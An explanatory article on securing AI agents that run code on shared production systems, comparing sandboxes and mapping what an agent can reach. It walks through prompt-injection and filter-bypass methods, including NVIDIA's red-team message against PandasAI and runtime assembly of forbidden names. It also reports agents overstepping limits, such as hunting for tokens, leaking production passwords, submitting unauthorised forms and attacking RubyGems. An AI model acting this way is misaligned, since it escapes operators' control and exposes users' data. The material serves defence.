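# Security risks of AI agents that run code, install packages and execute shell commands on shared production systems

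## How an agent runs code, and what makes a production system shared

A language model takes a prompt and returns text. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) describes an agent as observing the current state of its task, picking an action, carrying it out, and reasoning over the result to decide on the next step. The action is often a shell command, a line of text that tells the operating system to run a program. An agent with a shell can do nearly anything a person at the same keyboard could, including writing programs, installing software and deleting files.

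Running code makes agents useful, but it also creates the security problem, because a program can damage or expose whatever it can reach. On a spare machine with nothing on it, a bad command wastes a few minutes. A shared production system consists of live machines and services that users depend on and that several workloads or customers use at once. There, the same command may reach other users' data, working passwords, and internal services that accept any request from inside the network.

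### One request through the loop

When a user uploads a spreadsheet of sales figures and asks for a chart, the request goes first to the harness, the ordinary software around the model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as sequencing the agent's steps, handling failures and setting the constraints on what may run.

The model outputs a short Python program as text. The harness passes it to a tool, which starts a process to run it. A process is a running program with its own memory and an attached user account. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls every process's access to memory, files, devices and the network. When the program tries to open the spreadsheet, the kernel checks whether that account may read the file, but not who wrote the program. If an administrator's account started the tool, the model's program runs with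 an administrator's rights.

Now suppose the program stops with an error because a plotting library is missing. The error text goes back to the model, which writes a new command, `pip install`, followed by the library's name. Pip, the standard installer for Python, fetches the library from a package registry, a public store such as PyPI from which anyone can install software by name. This requires outbound access, meaning permission to open network connections to other systems. The model then runs its program again, and the chart appears as an image file. The output returns to the model, which writes a sentence or two for the user. A model can keep rewriting and rerunning failed code until it works, according to OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, the guide to that company's tool for running Python.

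Real runs are less direct than this. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave several models a bare Linux machine with three tools: a shell, a file editor, and a command to declare the task finished. A run ended when the model declared the task finished or reached a limit on turns. In one chemistry task, the model had to predict molecular properties from the names of compounds. It first installed a chemistry library, which failed to load because of a version conflict. By the eighth turn it had installed Java, which nobody had asked for. It then looked up a program on GitHub, installed it as a system package, and ran it on the eighteenth turn. The system installer it used normally requires administrator rights, so the model's shell presumably had them, at least inside its own environment. Across the chemistry tasks, downloads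 and installations occurred in 18.4 percent of turns.

Pip's *Secure installs* says that, by default, installing a package "involves running arbitrary code from distributions". Whether this happens depends on how the author published the package. Some packages come as wheels, which are prebuilt archives. According to Veracode's *Python Package Installation Attacks*, pip only unpacks a wheel and runs none of its code during installation. Other packages come as source that pip must first build by running a program the package specifies. That program is the Python version of an install script, which is code that runs automatically when someone installs a package.

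The procedure in pip's *Build System Interface* includes an "isolated" build environment, but this is only a temporary directory that keeps the build's Python libraries separate from the user's own. It doesn't limit which files the build code can read or which machines it can contact. pip also doesn't drop any privileges before the build starts, which is why zahlman, in *Python packaging*, warns against running it as administrator.

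A wheel only delays running the library's code, because the agent installed the library to use it and the model's program will load it a few seconds later. Most libraries also bring in others, any of which may come as source. A request for one chart can therefore run code written by the model, the library's author and several other developers, all under a single account.

Some providers remove this step. The container in Anthropic's *Code execution tool* has no internet access, so the model can draw the chart only with libraries that Anthropic installed beforehand. These include the common plotting libraries, but the chemistry run above would have stopped at its first command.

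### What the agent shares with everyone else

An operator usually puts the process that draws the chart in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to limit what the code can read, change or contact. A container is an isolated group of processes that shares the kernel of the machine it runs on, called the host. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, which generally makes it a stronger boundary than a container. Product names don't reliably show which one is in use. For example, OpenAI uses the word "container" for something it describes as a fully sandboxed virtual machine.

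Many companies run their containers with Kubernetes, which spreads them over a group of machines called a cluster. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* describes two ways of sharing a cluster. Several teams in one organisation may use it, usually with some trust between them. Or a software vendor may use it to run a separate copy of its product for each customer. These customers never see the cluster and have no reason to trust one another. A coding agent for a company's own engineers normally runs in the first kind of cluster. An agent that draws charts for a vendor's customers runs in the second, where a mistake can show one customer's figures to another.

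In either case, "shared" covers several things, and an operator can separate some of them while leaving others shared. The most basic is the kernel. If the chart program exploits a kernel flaw, it can escape its container and reach the other processes and files on that host.

Unless someone sets a policy against it, Kubernetes also allows every pod (its unit of one or more containers) to communicate over the network with every other pod in the cluster, without encryption. Its name service, which translates the names of services into addresses, answers lookups across the whole cluster by default. Generated code could therefore find the billing service by looking up its name.

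Companies often keep a package mirror, an internal server that fetches and stores packages so that workloads don't have to contact the public registry. The agent may get the plotting library from this mirror. If one agent's request brings a bad package into the mirror, other workloads that use the mirror can then install it too.

A service account, which is an identity for a program rather than a person, is easier to overlook. It comes with a credential (a password, key or token) that lets its holder act on a system. Kubernetes assigns every pod a service account and, according to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, places that account's credential inside the pod unless someone turns the feature off. The chart program can then read the credential like any other file. This matters little in a fresh cluster with access control enabled, because the default account can do almost nothing. But if an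 administrator grants that account a right that one workload needs, every other pod under the same account gains it too, including the pod where the agent is drawing charts.

If the harness gives the agent a database credential to fetch sales figures directly, the generated code can read every row the credential covers, even though the user asked about only one region. The database doesn't receive the user's request, so it can't use the request to restrict what the code reads.

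Google Cloud warns in its guide to shared clusters that standard graphics processors do not automatically clear their memory between pods, so data can pass from one pod to the next. It also says that Kubernetes "cannot guarantee perfectly secure isolation between tenants", and suggests that operators might keep untrusted outside code off machines that process sensitive information. Code generated by an agent plausibly counts as untrusted outside code, even when the agent is the company's own, because outside text can influence what the model writes.

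A demo environment is a separate setup for trials, with no live data and no credentials for live systems. Cheng and colleagues ran their experiments in something close to one. Their instructions told the model that it was in a safe, isolated space where it could explore freely. This was true, because each container used only about 200 megabytes of memory at its peak and the experimenters could discard it afterwards. An agent that deletes half the files in such a container wastes only a little computing time. On a production server the same instruction would be false, but the model might run exactly the same commands. Good behaviour in a demo is therefore weak evidence about production, because the demo contains very little that the agent could have harmed.

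A computer that holds production passwords is not a test machine, even if people call it one. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on a coding agent that was doing a routine code review, which sounds like a harmless trial task. The agent could not find its configuration file, so it read all the computer's environment variables, the named settings in which programs often keep their passwords, and leaked live production passwords.

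### Four causes of harm

No attacker was involved in that incident, and the same is true of many of the failures that worry operators. The simplest of these is a mistake by the model. In a March 2026 post about its coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic gives the example of an agent that mistakes a resource for a test copy when other people are using it. The agent's command would be correct if the resource were a test copy. This error is easy to make on a shared system because a shared database and a private one can look identical from the shell.

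A model may also interpret its task correctly but take unauthorised steps to complete it, such as using a credential it finds or deleting something in its way. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour. Its examples include an agent that deleted branches of a remote code repository, one that uploaded a GitHub token to a computing cluster, and one that attempted to change the structure of a production database. This behaviour can be hard to distinguish from an honest mistake. The agent in Udinmwen's report could fit either category, depending on whether the model had any indication that those variables were off limits. The distinction matters in practice because clearer labels on test and live systems might prevent a mistake but would do little to stop a model that has identified the system as live and proceeds anyway.

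In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. In the chart example, the hidden text could be in a spreadsheet cell. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes the same technique in Microsoft's service for managing software projects, where hidden text could lead a coding agent to use the developer's permissions to access sensitive data.

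David C's title compares this attack with an older one, in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers solved that problem by having the database treat the form's contents strictly as data. He argues that nothing equivalent exists for language models, because a model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and the user's request and the spreadsheet's contents arrive in the same stream. Developers can lower the attack's success rate by training models to resist it or by marking the untrusted parts, but he doubts that anyone will ever eliminate it. He advises assuming that it will sometimes succeed and judging the damage by what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, which is a great deal if the agent has a shell on a production host.

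The last cause is a malicious package, which already contains the hostile code. The agent only has to install it, so the attack doesn't depend on fooling the model with a hidden instruction. Agents have widened this old problem by creating new kinds of package, such as "skills", which are add-ons that teach an agent a procedure. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) cites a count of over 300 malicious skills on repositories such as ClawHub.

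Anthropic's list of causes has no separate entry for packages. It does include a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own, but the company wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice. The exact list matters less to someone who runs a shared system, because in every case the harmful command comes from a legitimate process with valid permissions, and the kernel treats it like any other command. Anthropic similarly concludes that the defence against all four of its causes is to block the action.

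### Why code review comes too late

In ordinary software development, a programmer writes a change, a colleague reviews it, tests run, and somebody decides when to release it. This takes hours or days, and it catches errors because a person who knows the system reads the code before it runs on a live system.

Generated code, meaning programs and commands that run without anyone reading them first, skips all of this. Anthropic's code execution service runs each command on its own servers and returns the result to the model within the same request, with no person in between. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the stronger models took 12.6 turns per task on average, and running code took less than 4 percent of the total time. A reviewer who read everything first might have to interrupt a single task a dozen times, mostly to approve harmless commands. Practice is moving toward less human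 review. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, noted that from 14 August new sessions on most Claude Code plans would start in a mode that leaves part of the approval to software.

Giving reviewers more time would not fully solve the problem either. A `pip install` command shows very little about what will run, because that depends on what the registry supplies at that moment and on the package's dependencies. Many shell commands also never enter the repository, where reviewers normally look.

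An obvious substitute is a program that inspects generated code and rejects the dangerous parts. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes how the company's red team, whose job is to attack its own systems, got past such a filter in an internal tool much like the chart agent. The tool, which relied on the PandasAI library, turned questions about data into Python and ran the result directly inside the application. PandasAI filtered the code, but the team reached forbidden functions through other libraries that the permitted ones had already loaded, and could then run commands of their choosing on the machine. PandasAI's maintainers later added a check by a language model, which NVIDIA expects attackers to bypass as well, and an extension that runs the code in a container, away from the application.

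## Listing what the agent can reach

PandasAI's container extension runs generated code in a container outside the application, but the code may still have access to a network connection, a shared folder or a database password there. An operator therefore needs to know what the code can reach before choosing how to confine it. Security engineers call the full set of these means of access the threat surface.

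To map what the agent can reach, the operator lists the agent's abilities and the assets worth protecting, then looks for a path from each ability to each asset. Most agents of this kind can write files, run commands, install packages and call APIs, the interfaces through which one program uses another. The operator has twenty pairs to check, because each of these four abilities is paired with five assets: the host's kernel, other users' data, credentials, internal services, and systems that belong to outsiders.

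A direct path uses only the agent's own code, such as a command that reads a password from a file. An indirect path also uses a program with more access, which acts on a file the agent's code has changed or a request it has sent.

The abilities overlap. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes running commands as the broadest, because an unrestricted command can also use the network, read secrets and install packages. It still makes sense to check the others separately, since an operator might remove the shell and assume the problem is gone. NVIDIA's red team reports in *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* that tools for reading and writing files often opened unexpected ways to run code even without a shell.

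An agent's list of tools doesn't show everything it can reach. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) uses the term "ambient authority" for rights a program has only because of where it runs, such as access to a password in an environment variable or to an internal network. Often nobody decided to give the agent these rights, so they are easy to overlook. The surest way to find them is to open a shell in the container under the agent's account and look at the settings, folders and network addresses available there.

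Outside systems count as assets because an agent can do harm there too. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Cuts Live Internet Access for Internal AI Tests* (2026), Anthropic ended live internet access for its internal evaluations after Claude exploited injection flaws (weaknesses that let input act as commands) and submitted a form without authorisation.

### A data-analysis agent on a shared cluster

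Suppose a vendor of sales software offers its customers an agent that answers questions about their sales figures. Each session gets its own container, on machines that also run other customers' sessions. The container has a shell, a folder on shared storage, a database password in an environment variable, a Kubernetes service account, a package mirror and unrestricted network access. The agent can also call three internal services: the database, a scheduler that runs jobs, and a report service that turns results into web pages and fetches any images those pages link to.

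The table gives one path for each pair. "Remains" marks a path that still works after the operator blocks the container's connections to the internet but not to the internal network.

| | Host kernel | Other users' data | Credentials | Internal services | Outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Write files** | A program on the host runs a file from a shared folder. Remains | Code overwrites another customer's file in shared storage. Remains | An altered settings file sends another program's password to the wrong address. Remains, if that program has internet access | The scheduler runs an altered job script. Remains | A finished report links to an attacker's site. Remains |
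| **Run commands** | A command exploits a kernel flaw. Remains | A command reads files in shared storage. Remains | A command reads the environment variables. Remains | A command connects to the billing service. Remains | A command connects to any server. Closed, but name lookups may still get out |
| **Install packages** | An install script exploits a kernel flaw. Remains | A bad package in the mirror reaches other customers' sessions. Remains | An install script reads the environment variables. Remains | An install script connects to the billing service. Remains | pip downloads from any public address. Closed, but the mirror still fetches packages |
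| **Call APIs** | The cluster's API starts a container with access to the host, if the service account allows it. Remains | The database returns every customer's rows. Remains | The cluster's API returns stored passwords, if the service account allows it. Remains | The scheduler starts a job that has more rights than the agent. Remains | The report service fetches a page from an attacker's server. Remains |

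Blocking the container's internet access leaves eighteen of the twenty pairs connected. In the other two, it closes the direct connection, but another connection may replace it.

An agent may also be able to reach credentials outside its container. Machines in a cloud can usually get information about themselves from a local address called the metadata service. Rancher's *Kubernetes Security Best Practices* warns that containers on hosted Kubernetes can reach this address by default and may find the host machine's cloud credentials there. Blocking internet access may not block this address, because it is local. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* describes this path to credentials in a code interpreter that Amazon hosts for agents.

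JupyterHub gives many users their own Python notebooks on one cluster, so it has nearly the same problem as the vendor, except that people write the code. The defaults described in JupyterHub's *Security* would close several of the paths above. They block the metadata address, keep the Kubernetes credential out of users' containers and, since version 2.0.0 of the installation package, block connections from notebooks to most private addresses in the cluster. But *Security* also warns that a cluster may silently ignore such network rules, because the component that enforces them is optional. An operator should therefore test each path from inside the container before marking it closed.

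The substitutes in the last column have worked in practice. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) examined a mode of the Amazon service that Amazon had advertised as completely isolated. Code inside it could still look up names on outside servers and smuggle data out in those names. Amazon closed that path in April 2026. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* then showed that code could exchange data with outsiders through Amazon's storage service, which the mode deliberately leaves open. More generally, *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) notes that one approved address can serve many parties, including an attacker.

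Blocking internet access is still worthwhile, because stolen data is of little use to an attacker who can't get it out. When outbound limits were strict, NVIDIA's red team had to work entirely through the agent, which was slower and less reliable. Even so, the team could often extract credentials by leading the agent, over several messages, to print them in its chat replies, which the container's network rules don't cover.

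The right answer for a pair can also change during a task. Wang and Zheng note that installing packages requires network access and write permissions that the later test run should not keep. If the operator removes these after installation, the test run has fewer paths.

### How a question becomes a command

The table covers the case where an attacker can choose what the agent runs. This may require very little, since the NVIDIA red team attacked the analytics tool just by typing into its question box.

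For each question, the tool used a prompt to check that the topic was acceptable, and another step extracted the data request and plot type. A model then wrote Python, which the application ran. The team wrote one message to get past all these steps. Part of it imitated the tool's internal format and ended with a line marking the request as allowed. Another part contained instructions for the extraction step to copy a block of text into the data field. That block contained a statement to the code-writing model that the work was already done and an instruction to return the Python supplied.

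The supplied Python code reached `os`, a module that can run shell commands, through pandas. Pandas was a permitted data library and had already loaded `os`. The shell command was encoded in Base64, which turns text into letters and digits that a person can't read at a glance. In the published example, the command only created an empty file to prove that it had run.

The CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025) reports that the code ran with all the rights of the PandasAI process, and that an attacker could then attack connected services. In the vendor's cluster, anyone who could type a question would control everything in the "run commands" row.

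Someone other than the user can also carry out the attack by putting instructions in an uploaded spreadsheet, as BeyondTrust did in its demonstration against the Amazon service.

An input filter has to separate harmful requests from legitimate ones, which is hard when the tool exists to turn free text into programs. Goel tested such a filter on an agent built on GPT-5.1 that read files containing hidden instructions. The agent behaved unsafely in nine of ten runs without the filter and five of ten with it. The filtered runs also took much longer because the agent kept retrying around the filtered content. In another test, the agent exposed secrets from its environment variables in all ten runs, and in none after Goel removed them. Ten runs with one model give only rough figures, but the second result hardly depends on the sample because code can't read secrets that have been removed from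 its environment.

A filter that checks code before it runs can miss behavior that depends on values created during the run. Another of NVIDIA's examples added an entry to a list of permitted names and then assembled the word `os` from other characters as it ran, so a filter searching the text for that word would not have found it.

Fixing such gaps one at a time was slow. An outside researcher publicly reported the first problem in April 2023, and NVIDIA reported more in June 2024. PandasAI's maintainers released fixes that July and confirmed them on 20 November. Five days later, NVIDIA sent a new example that got past the fixes.

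Running the code in a separate container keeps the attacker's command away from the application's memory, files and passwords. The attacker's message is still just as likely to work, and the command still runs. If each user has a separate container, NVIDIA expects the damage to stay within that user's session. This protection depends on what else is in the container. The vendor's cluster already runs the generated code in a container, but the operator created the paths in the table by putting a database password inside and connecting the container to everything else.

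*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) classifies failures by the boundary where isolation first breaks. In the analytics tool, it first broke between user and agent, when a question acted as an instruction. The harm came later, when the application ran the code. An operator can control the boundary around code execution more reliably, because the kernel and other ordinary software enforce it, while the boundary between user and agent depends on how a model interprets text.

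### Paths through other programs

A container also gives little protection when programs outside it read files that the agent can write. Many programs read a settings file when they start, and some of these files contain commands. NVIDIA's red team gives the example of `.bashrc`, a file of commands that a common Linux shell runs when it opens. An agent that can write to this file doesn't need its own shell to run commands, because another process will run them later with that process's permissions.

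Coding tools have added more files of this kind. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* discusses hooks, which are commands that a coding tool runs automatically at certain events, often outside the sandbox. A malicious hook in a shared code repository can affect everyone who copies the repository. Other settings files contain web addresses, and an agent that changes an address can redirect a program's sensitive data to an attacker.

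Even a file with no commands in it can do harm. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II* describes how a single injected prompt could start a background process in ChatGPT's code sandbox. The process watches for documents the user uploads and replaces their links with phishing links. It can run for as long as the session lasts, which may be several hours. Because the user then downloads the document and perhaps sends it to colleagues, the attack works even if the sandbox has no network connection.

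An agent can also get around a sandbox through services that act on request, such as the pipelines that software teams commonly use to build, test and release code automatically. Goel says pipelines often have production credentials and permission to release software, so an agent in a restricted container can use both by starting a pipeline. In his experiment, scripts that the agent ran through a pipeline leaked secrets in all ten runs. A policy check on the scripts stopped every leak, a better result than his input filter achieved. However, the PandasAI case suggests that a determined attacker would try to disguise the script.

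An agent may also be able to run code on a service that belongs to strangers. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) reports that AI agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, the package registry for the Ruby language, on 11 May 2026. The agents then used RubyDoc.info, a site that builds documentation for Ruby packages, to run code of their choosing. Kitts and colleagues believe that these were OpenAI's internal agents, but their evidence was the public packages, and they did not have the agents' reasoning.

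To find indirect paths, the operator can list every program that reads the agent's files and every service that accepts its requests, then check what each one can reach. Services with internet access deserve particular attention because agents in an isolated environment may get out through them. Horatau (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that OpenAI's agents got out this way before they broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

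### The same path under each cause of harm

All four causes can lead to harm through the same access. For example, the database password in the vendor's container lets generated code read every customer's sales.

The model may mistakenly query the database as if it held only one customer's figures. It then requests every row and draws a chart that includes a competitor's sales. The query looks normal, so the customer may be the first to notice.

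An overeager model may start with a narrower tool that returns only the right customer's rows. If that tool fails, the model looks for another way to get the data. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. In the vendor's container, the same search would find the database password almost immediately.

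In a prompt injection, a supplier might send the customer a spreadsheet with a hidden cell instructing the model to copy other customers' rows into the finished report. The supplier expects to receive that report, so the customer willingly sends it with the other customers' data inside.

A malicious package's install script reads the environment variable and queries the database, but the agent's record shows only that it installed a plotting library.

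Replacing the password with one that can read only the current customer's rows would protect the other customers in all four cases.

The operator can't remove a path that the task needs, but can restrict it. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to cancel a job, and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. An agent that cancels jobs needs access to the scheduler, but the operator can limit that access to jobs started by the user who made the request.

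## Choosing how to isolate the code from the host and its other users

The operator can limit access to the scheduler because it is a separate program that can reject requests. Generated code also makes requests to a kernel, known as system calls, whenever it opens a file or a network connection. Isolation methods differ mainly in which kernel receives these calls and how much separates it from the host.

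In the sales vendor's cluster, the agent's program might try to open another customer's figures on the host's disk and then to connect to the billing service.

### Following the two requests

Without a sandbox, both calls go straight to the host's kernel. If the agent uses an account that serves every customer, the file opens without any safeguard failing first, because the code is already on the host.

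An operator can attach extra rules to a process. On Linux, Landlock limits the folders and network ports that a process may use, and seccomp blocks chosen system calls. The host's kernel still receives the call to open the other customer's file, but refuses it because the folder is not on the process's list of allowed folders. Port rules can't distinguish between services on the same port, so they would stop the connection to the billing service only if the agent needed no other service on that port. The code can get past these restrictions if a rule is too broad or the kernel has a flaw.

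The kernel gives processes in a container their own view of the file system, in which the path to the other customer's figures does not exist. They also get their own network connection, which in Kubernetes can reach the billing service by default. The host's kernel still handles every system call. Code can reach the host through a kernel flaw, a shared host folder, excessive rights, or a flaw in the software that starts containers. *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, covers three flaws of that last type in runc, a program that many container systems use. In it, AWS writes that it does not consider containers a security boundary and does not use them to separate its customers.

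gVisor, which Google developed, is a user-space kernel, meaning an ordinary program that does much of a kernel's work. It receives the call to open the file and looks only among the files that belong to the container. gVisor makes system calls of its own to the host's kernel, but from a much smaller set. The code would have to exploit gVisor first, and then usually find a flaw in the host's kernel that this smaller set can trigger. The network request still reaches the billing service unless a rule blocks it.

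A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel and few virtual devices. When code in the microVM opens a file, this kernel looks for it on a virtual disk that holds only the current session. Code that takes over the kernel must still exploit either KVM, the part of Linux that supports virtual machines, or the program that runs the microVM before it can escape. Amazon's version of that program, Firecracker, has a companion program called the jailer, which restricts the Firecracker process in case someone gets out of the microVM, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026).

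These layers have flaws too. The same bulletin reports a flaw in the jailer. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) reports a flaw in Firecracker that might have let an administrator inside the microVM run code on the host. Google Cloud (2026) lists a KVM flaw that could lead to an escape, though it had seen no attacks that used it.

A separate machine doesn't contain the other customer's file. Code that takes over the whole machine gains only what the current session already had, plus any credentials on the machine. If the machine also has its own cloud account, those credentials don't give access to anything that belongs to other customers. The code would need a network path or another credential to reach other customers' data.

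Each step makes the file harder to reach, but blocking the connection to the billing service still requires a separate network rule. A stolen database password also works as well from a microVM as from a container.

### What each type costs

In their paper on Sandlock, a tool that restricts a process without administrator rights, Wang and Zheng give start times of about 6 milliseconds for Sandlock, 30 for the similar tool bubblewrap, 100 for Firecracker, 200 for gVisor, and 300 for Docker, a common system for running containers. They describe benchmark runs only for Sandlock and Docker, so the other figures are rougher. gVisor often runs under Docker or Kubernetes, where starting it would involve much of the same set-up as starting an ordinary Docker container.

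Sources also disagree about the order. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) says that gVisor starts faster and uses fewer resources than a microVM, but gives no measurements of startup time or resource use. The table's memory entries and last row describe how each type works and are not measurements.

| Isolation | Start time | Memory | Compatibility |
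|---|---|---|---|
| **No sandbox** | None | None | Everything runs |
| **Process restrictions** | 6 ms (Sandlock), 30 ms (bubblewrap) | Very little | Common tools run once they have access to their temporary folders |
| **Container** | 300 ms (Docker) | Little, because containers share the host's kernel | Most Linux software runs |
| **gVisor** | 200 ms | An extra kernel program for each sandbox | Some programs fail or slow down |
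| **MicroVM** | 100 ms (Firecracker) | A full kernel for each sandbox | Most Linux software runs, but the host must support virtualization |
| **Separate machine** | Often tens of seconds or more | A whole machine | Everything runs |

Faster startup is a weak reason to choose a less secure sandbox. In a task of about a dozen turns, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, starting a new Docker container for every turn would add about four seconds, while using one container for the whole task would add about a third of a second. NVIDIA also notes that the overhead of virtualization is often modest compared with that of model calls.

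Where the microVM runs may matter more. Tan and colleagues say that gVisor is much cheaper at their scale because it can run inside ordinary rented virtual machines, whereas microVMs need physical hosts.

### Restricting a process with Sandlock

Sandlock is designed for a programmer's own computer, where an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. For each command, Sandlock starts a new process and holds it until the restrictions are in place. It passes fixed rules, such as which folders the command may read, to Landlock and seccomp, and the kernel enforces them from then on.

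Other decisions depend on information that exists only while the command runs, such as the address it tries to contact. The kernel then pauses the system call and passes it to a supervisor, a process outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the address and checks the copy against an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations. If the address is listed, the supervisor makes the connection itself using the copy; otherwise it refuses. If it only approved the original call, another part of the program could change the address between the check and the connection.

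Sandlock can also keep a command's file changes separate until the operator accepts or discards them. It doesn't do this for network requests, so a sent message can't be recalled. An operator can also connect commands with different rights. One command might read private data without network access and pass a summary to another that can use the network but can't open the data folder. The first command still writes the summary, so an injected instruction could make it hide private data there.

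Wang and Zheng ran ten checks on Sandlock, including attempts to read a file outside the permitted folders and to contact an unlisted host. Sandlock behaved as intended in all ten, but the checks did not test it against a determined attacker.

Sandlock had little effect on performance. On a workstation with 8 gigabytes of memory, the database program Redis ran as fast in Sandlock as it did without a sandbox, within measurement noise. In Docker it reached about 76 percent of that speed. Sending network messages through the supervisor added about 35 microseconds to a round trip, which is negligible for a call to a language model. Python, Node and other common build tools ran unmodified, but a wide range of software hasn't been tested. Sandlock requires Linux 6.12 or later.

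Wang and Zheng's design assumes that the host's kernel has no flaws that the code can exploit. They recommend a microVM when hostile customers might share a machine. The sales vendor could still use Sandlock inside each microVM, for example to keep an install script from reading the customer's spreadsheet.

### How one kernel flaw exposes every container

A flaw from April 2026, CVE-2026-31431, shows why Wang and Zheng make that recommendation. (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of security flaws.)

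When a program reads a file, the kernel keeps a copy in memory, in the page cache, so that later reads are faster. A host has only one page cache, so two containers that use the same underlying system file may read the same copy. This is normally safe because a program with read-only access to a file can't change the copy.

The flaw removed that protection. It let an ordinary program write four bytes of its choice into the cached copy of any file it could read, according to Google Cloud's *GKE* (2026), a list of security bulletins for the company's hosted Kubernetes service. An attacker could take over the host by altering a program that runs with administrator rights. The container's private view of the file system didn't prevent this, because the change happened in memory that all the containers shared.

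*CVE-2026-31431 (GCVE-0-2026-31431)* (2026), from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, reproduces the kernel developers' official record of the vulnerability. The record lists kernels from version 4.14, released in 2017, as affected until they receive a fix. It rates the severity at 7.8 out of 10 and lists local access with low privileges as a requirement for an attack.

The need for local access gives an ordinary server some protection, because an attacker must first get an account. On a host that runs generated code, the agent's shell already provides that access. The severity score is also based on damage staying within one security boundary, so it doesn't account for container escapes. An operator who prioritizes updates by severity score alone could easily rank this one too low.

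The developers published the record on 22 April. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaw as exploited on 1 May, and CIRCL separately confirmed an attack on a system that gave users a shell. Google Cloud announced fixed versions for its hosted clusters on 4 May, so operators of those clusters had only a workaround for about three days after CISA's listing.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) advises operators to reboot after installing a kernel update so that the fixed kernel is the one in use. It also warns that Linux distributors sometimes add a fix without visibly changing the version number, so an operator may need to check the distributor's notice.

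The kernel flaw CVE-2026-31431 did not affect containers that used gVisor. Between 28 April and 14 May 2026, Google Cloud published at least six bulletins about kernel flaws, and each listed gVisor users as unaffected. A microVM should also have limited the damage from CVE-2026-31431, because the code would have altered only the page cache of the microVM's own kernel.

Stricter settings on ordinary containers were less reliable. Google's default seccomp profile blocked one of the two attack routes for DirtyFrag, a pair of flaws. But CVE-2026-31431 affected Google's Autopilot clusters, which use that profile by default. Google Cloud advises against relying on containers as a security boundary because "container breakout vulnerabilities are very common".

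gVisor has its own blind spot. In June 2026, Google Cloud reported flaws in containerd, the program that prepares containers on its hosts. Someone with permission to create pods could exploit them to take over the host. containerd processes the relevant settings on the host before gVisor starts, so gVisor offered no protection. Whichever sandbox the sales vendor chooses, the agent's service account should therefore not have permission to create pods.

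### Tencent's comparison of gVisor with ordinary containers

gVisor reimplements the kernel's behaviour, so programs can fail if they depend on a detail it lacks or handles differently. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train AI agents. To find out how much software gVisor breaks, Tan and colleagues ran 74,379 test cases from ten sets of programming tasks, once in an ordinary container and once in gVisor, and compared how many passed.

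The pass rate was 86.78 percent in ordinary containers. In gVisor, it was 85.18 percent at first and 86.91 percent after the engineers fixed the faults they found. Most of the remaining failures occurred in both environments and came from unreliable tests or badly prepared software.

These figures measure whether software works correctly in gVisor. They don't measure speed, memory use or resistance to attack, and the cases did not cover graphics processors. The engineers used the same cases to find the faults and to measure the improvement, so other software may run into faults they never saw. The original gap of 1.6 percentage points, or about 1,200 cases, gives some idea of how often that might happen. A new user should see a smaller gap, because more than ten of the fixes are now in the public version of gVisor.

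The failures were concentrated in a few software projects, and one fix could repair hundreds of cases. An operator may therefore see no trouble until a customer uses an affected library, which then fails every time. Results also varied with the type of work. All 89 terminal tasks passed in ordinary containers, while 84 passed in gVisor before the fixes and 87 afterwards. An agent with a shell does similar work, so this small set may be a better guide for the sales vendor than the overall average.

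Some failures that looked like gVisor faults had other causes. One build of an Android mail program often failed in gVisor because two steps ran at once and one tried to delete a folder the other was still using. The same build also failed in five of seven runs in an ordinary container. gVisor's slower system calls only made this conflict more likely. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend repeating any failed task in an ordinary container before blaming gVisor.

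### What coding agents use

Most coding agents come with weaker isolation than Tencent's. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examined the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. Five, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, run commands in Docker containers. OpenAI's Codex CLI instead restricts the process with bubblewrap and Landlock on Linux.

Gemini CLI, Aider and OpenCode run in the user's own shell without isolation. mini-swe-agent starts a new shell for each command, but every shell has the same access. Cline records file changes so that the user can reverse them, and Moatless Tools can hold its edits in memory. Both features help after a bad edit, but neither prevents a command from reading a password. Agentless avoids most of the problem because its model never runs commands of its own choosing. Rombaut classifies none of the 13 agents as using gVisor or a microVM.

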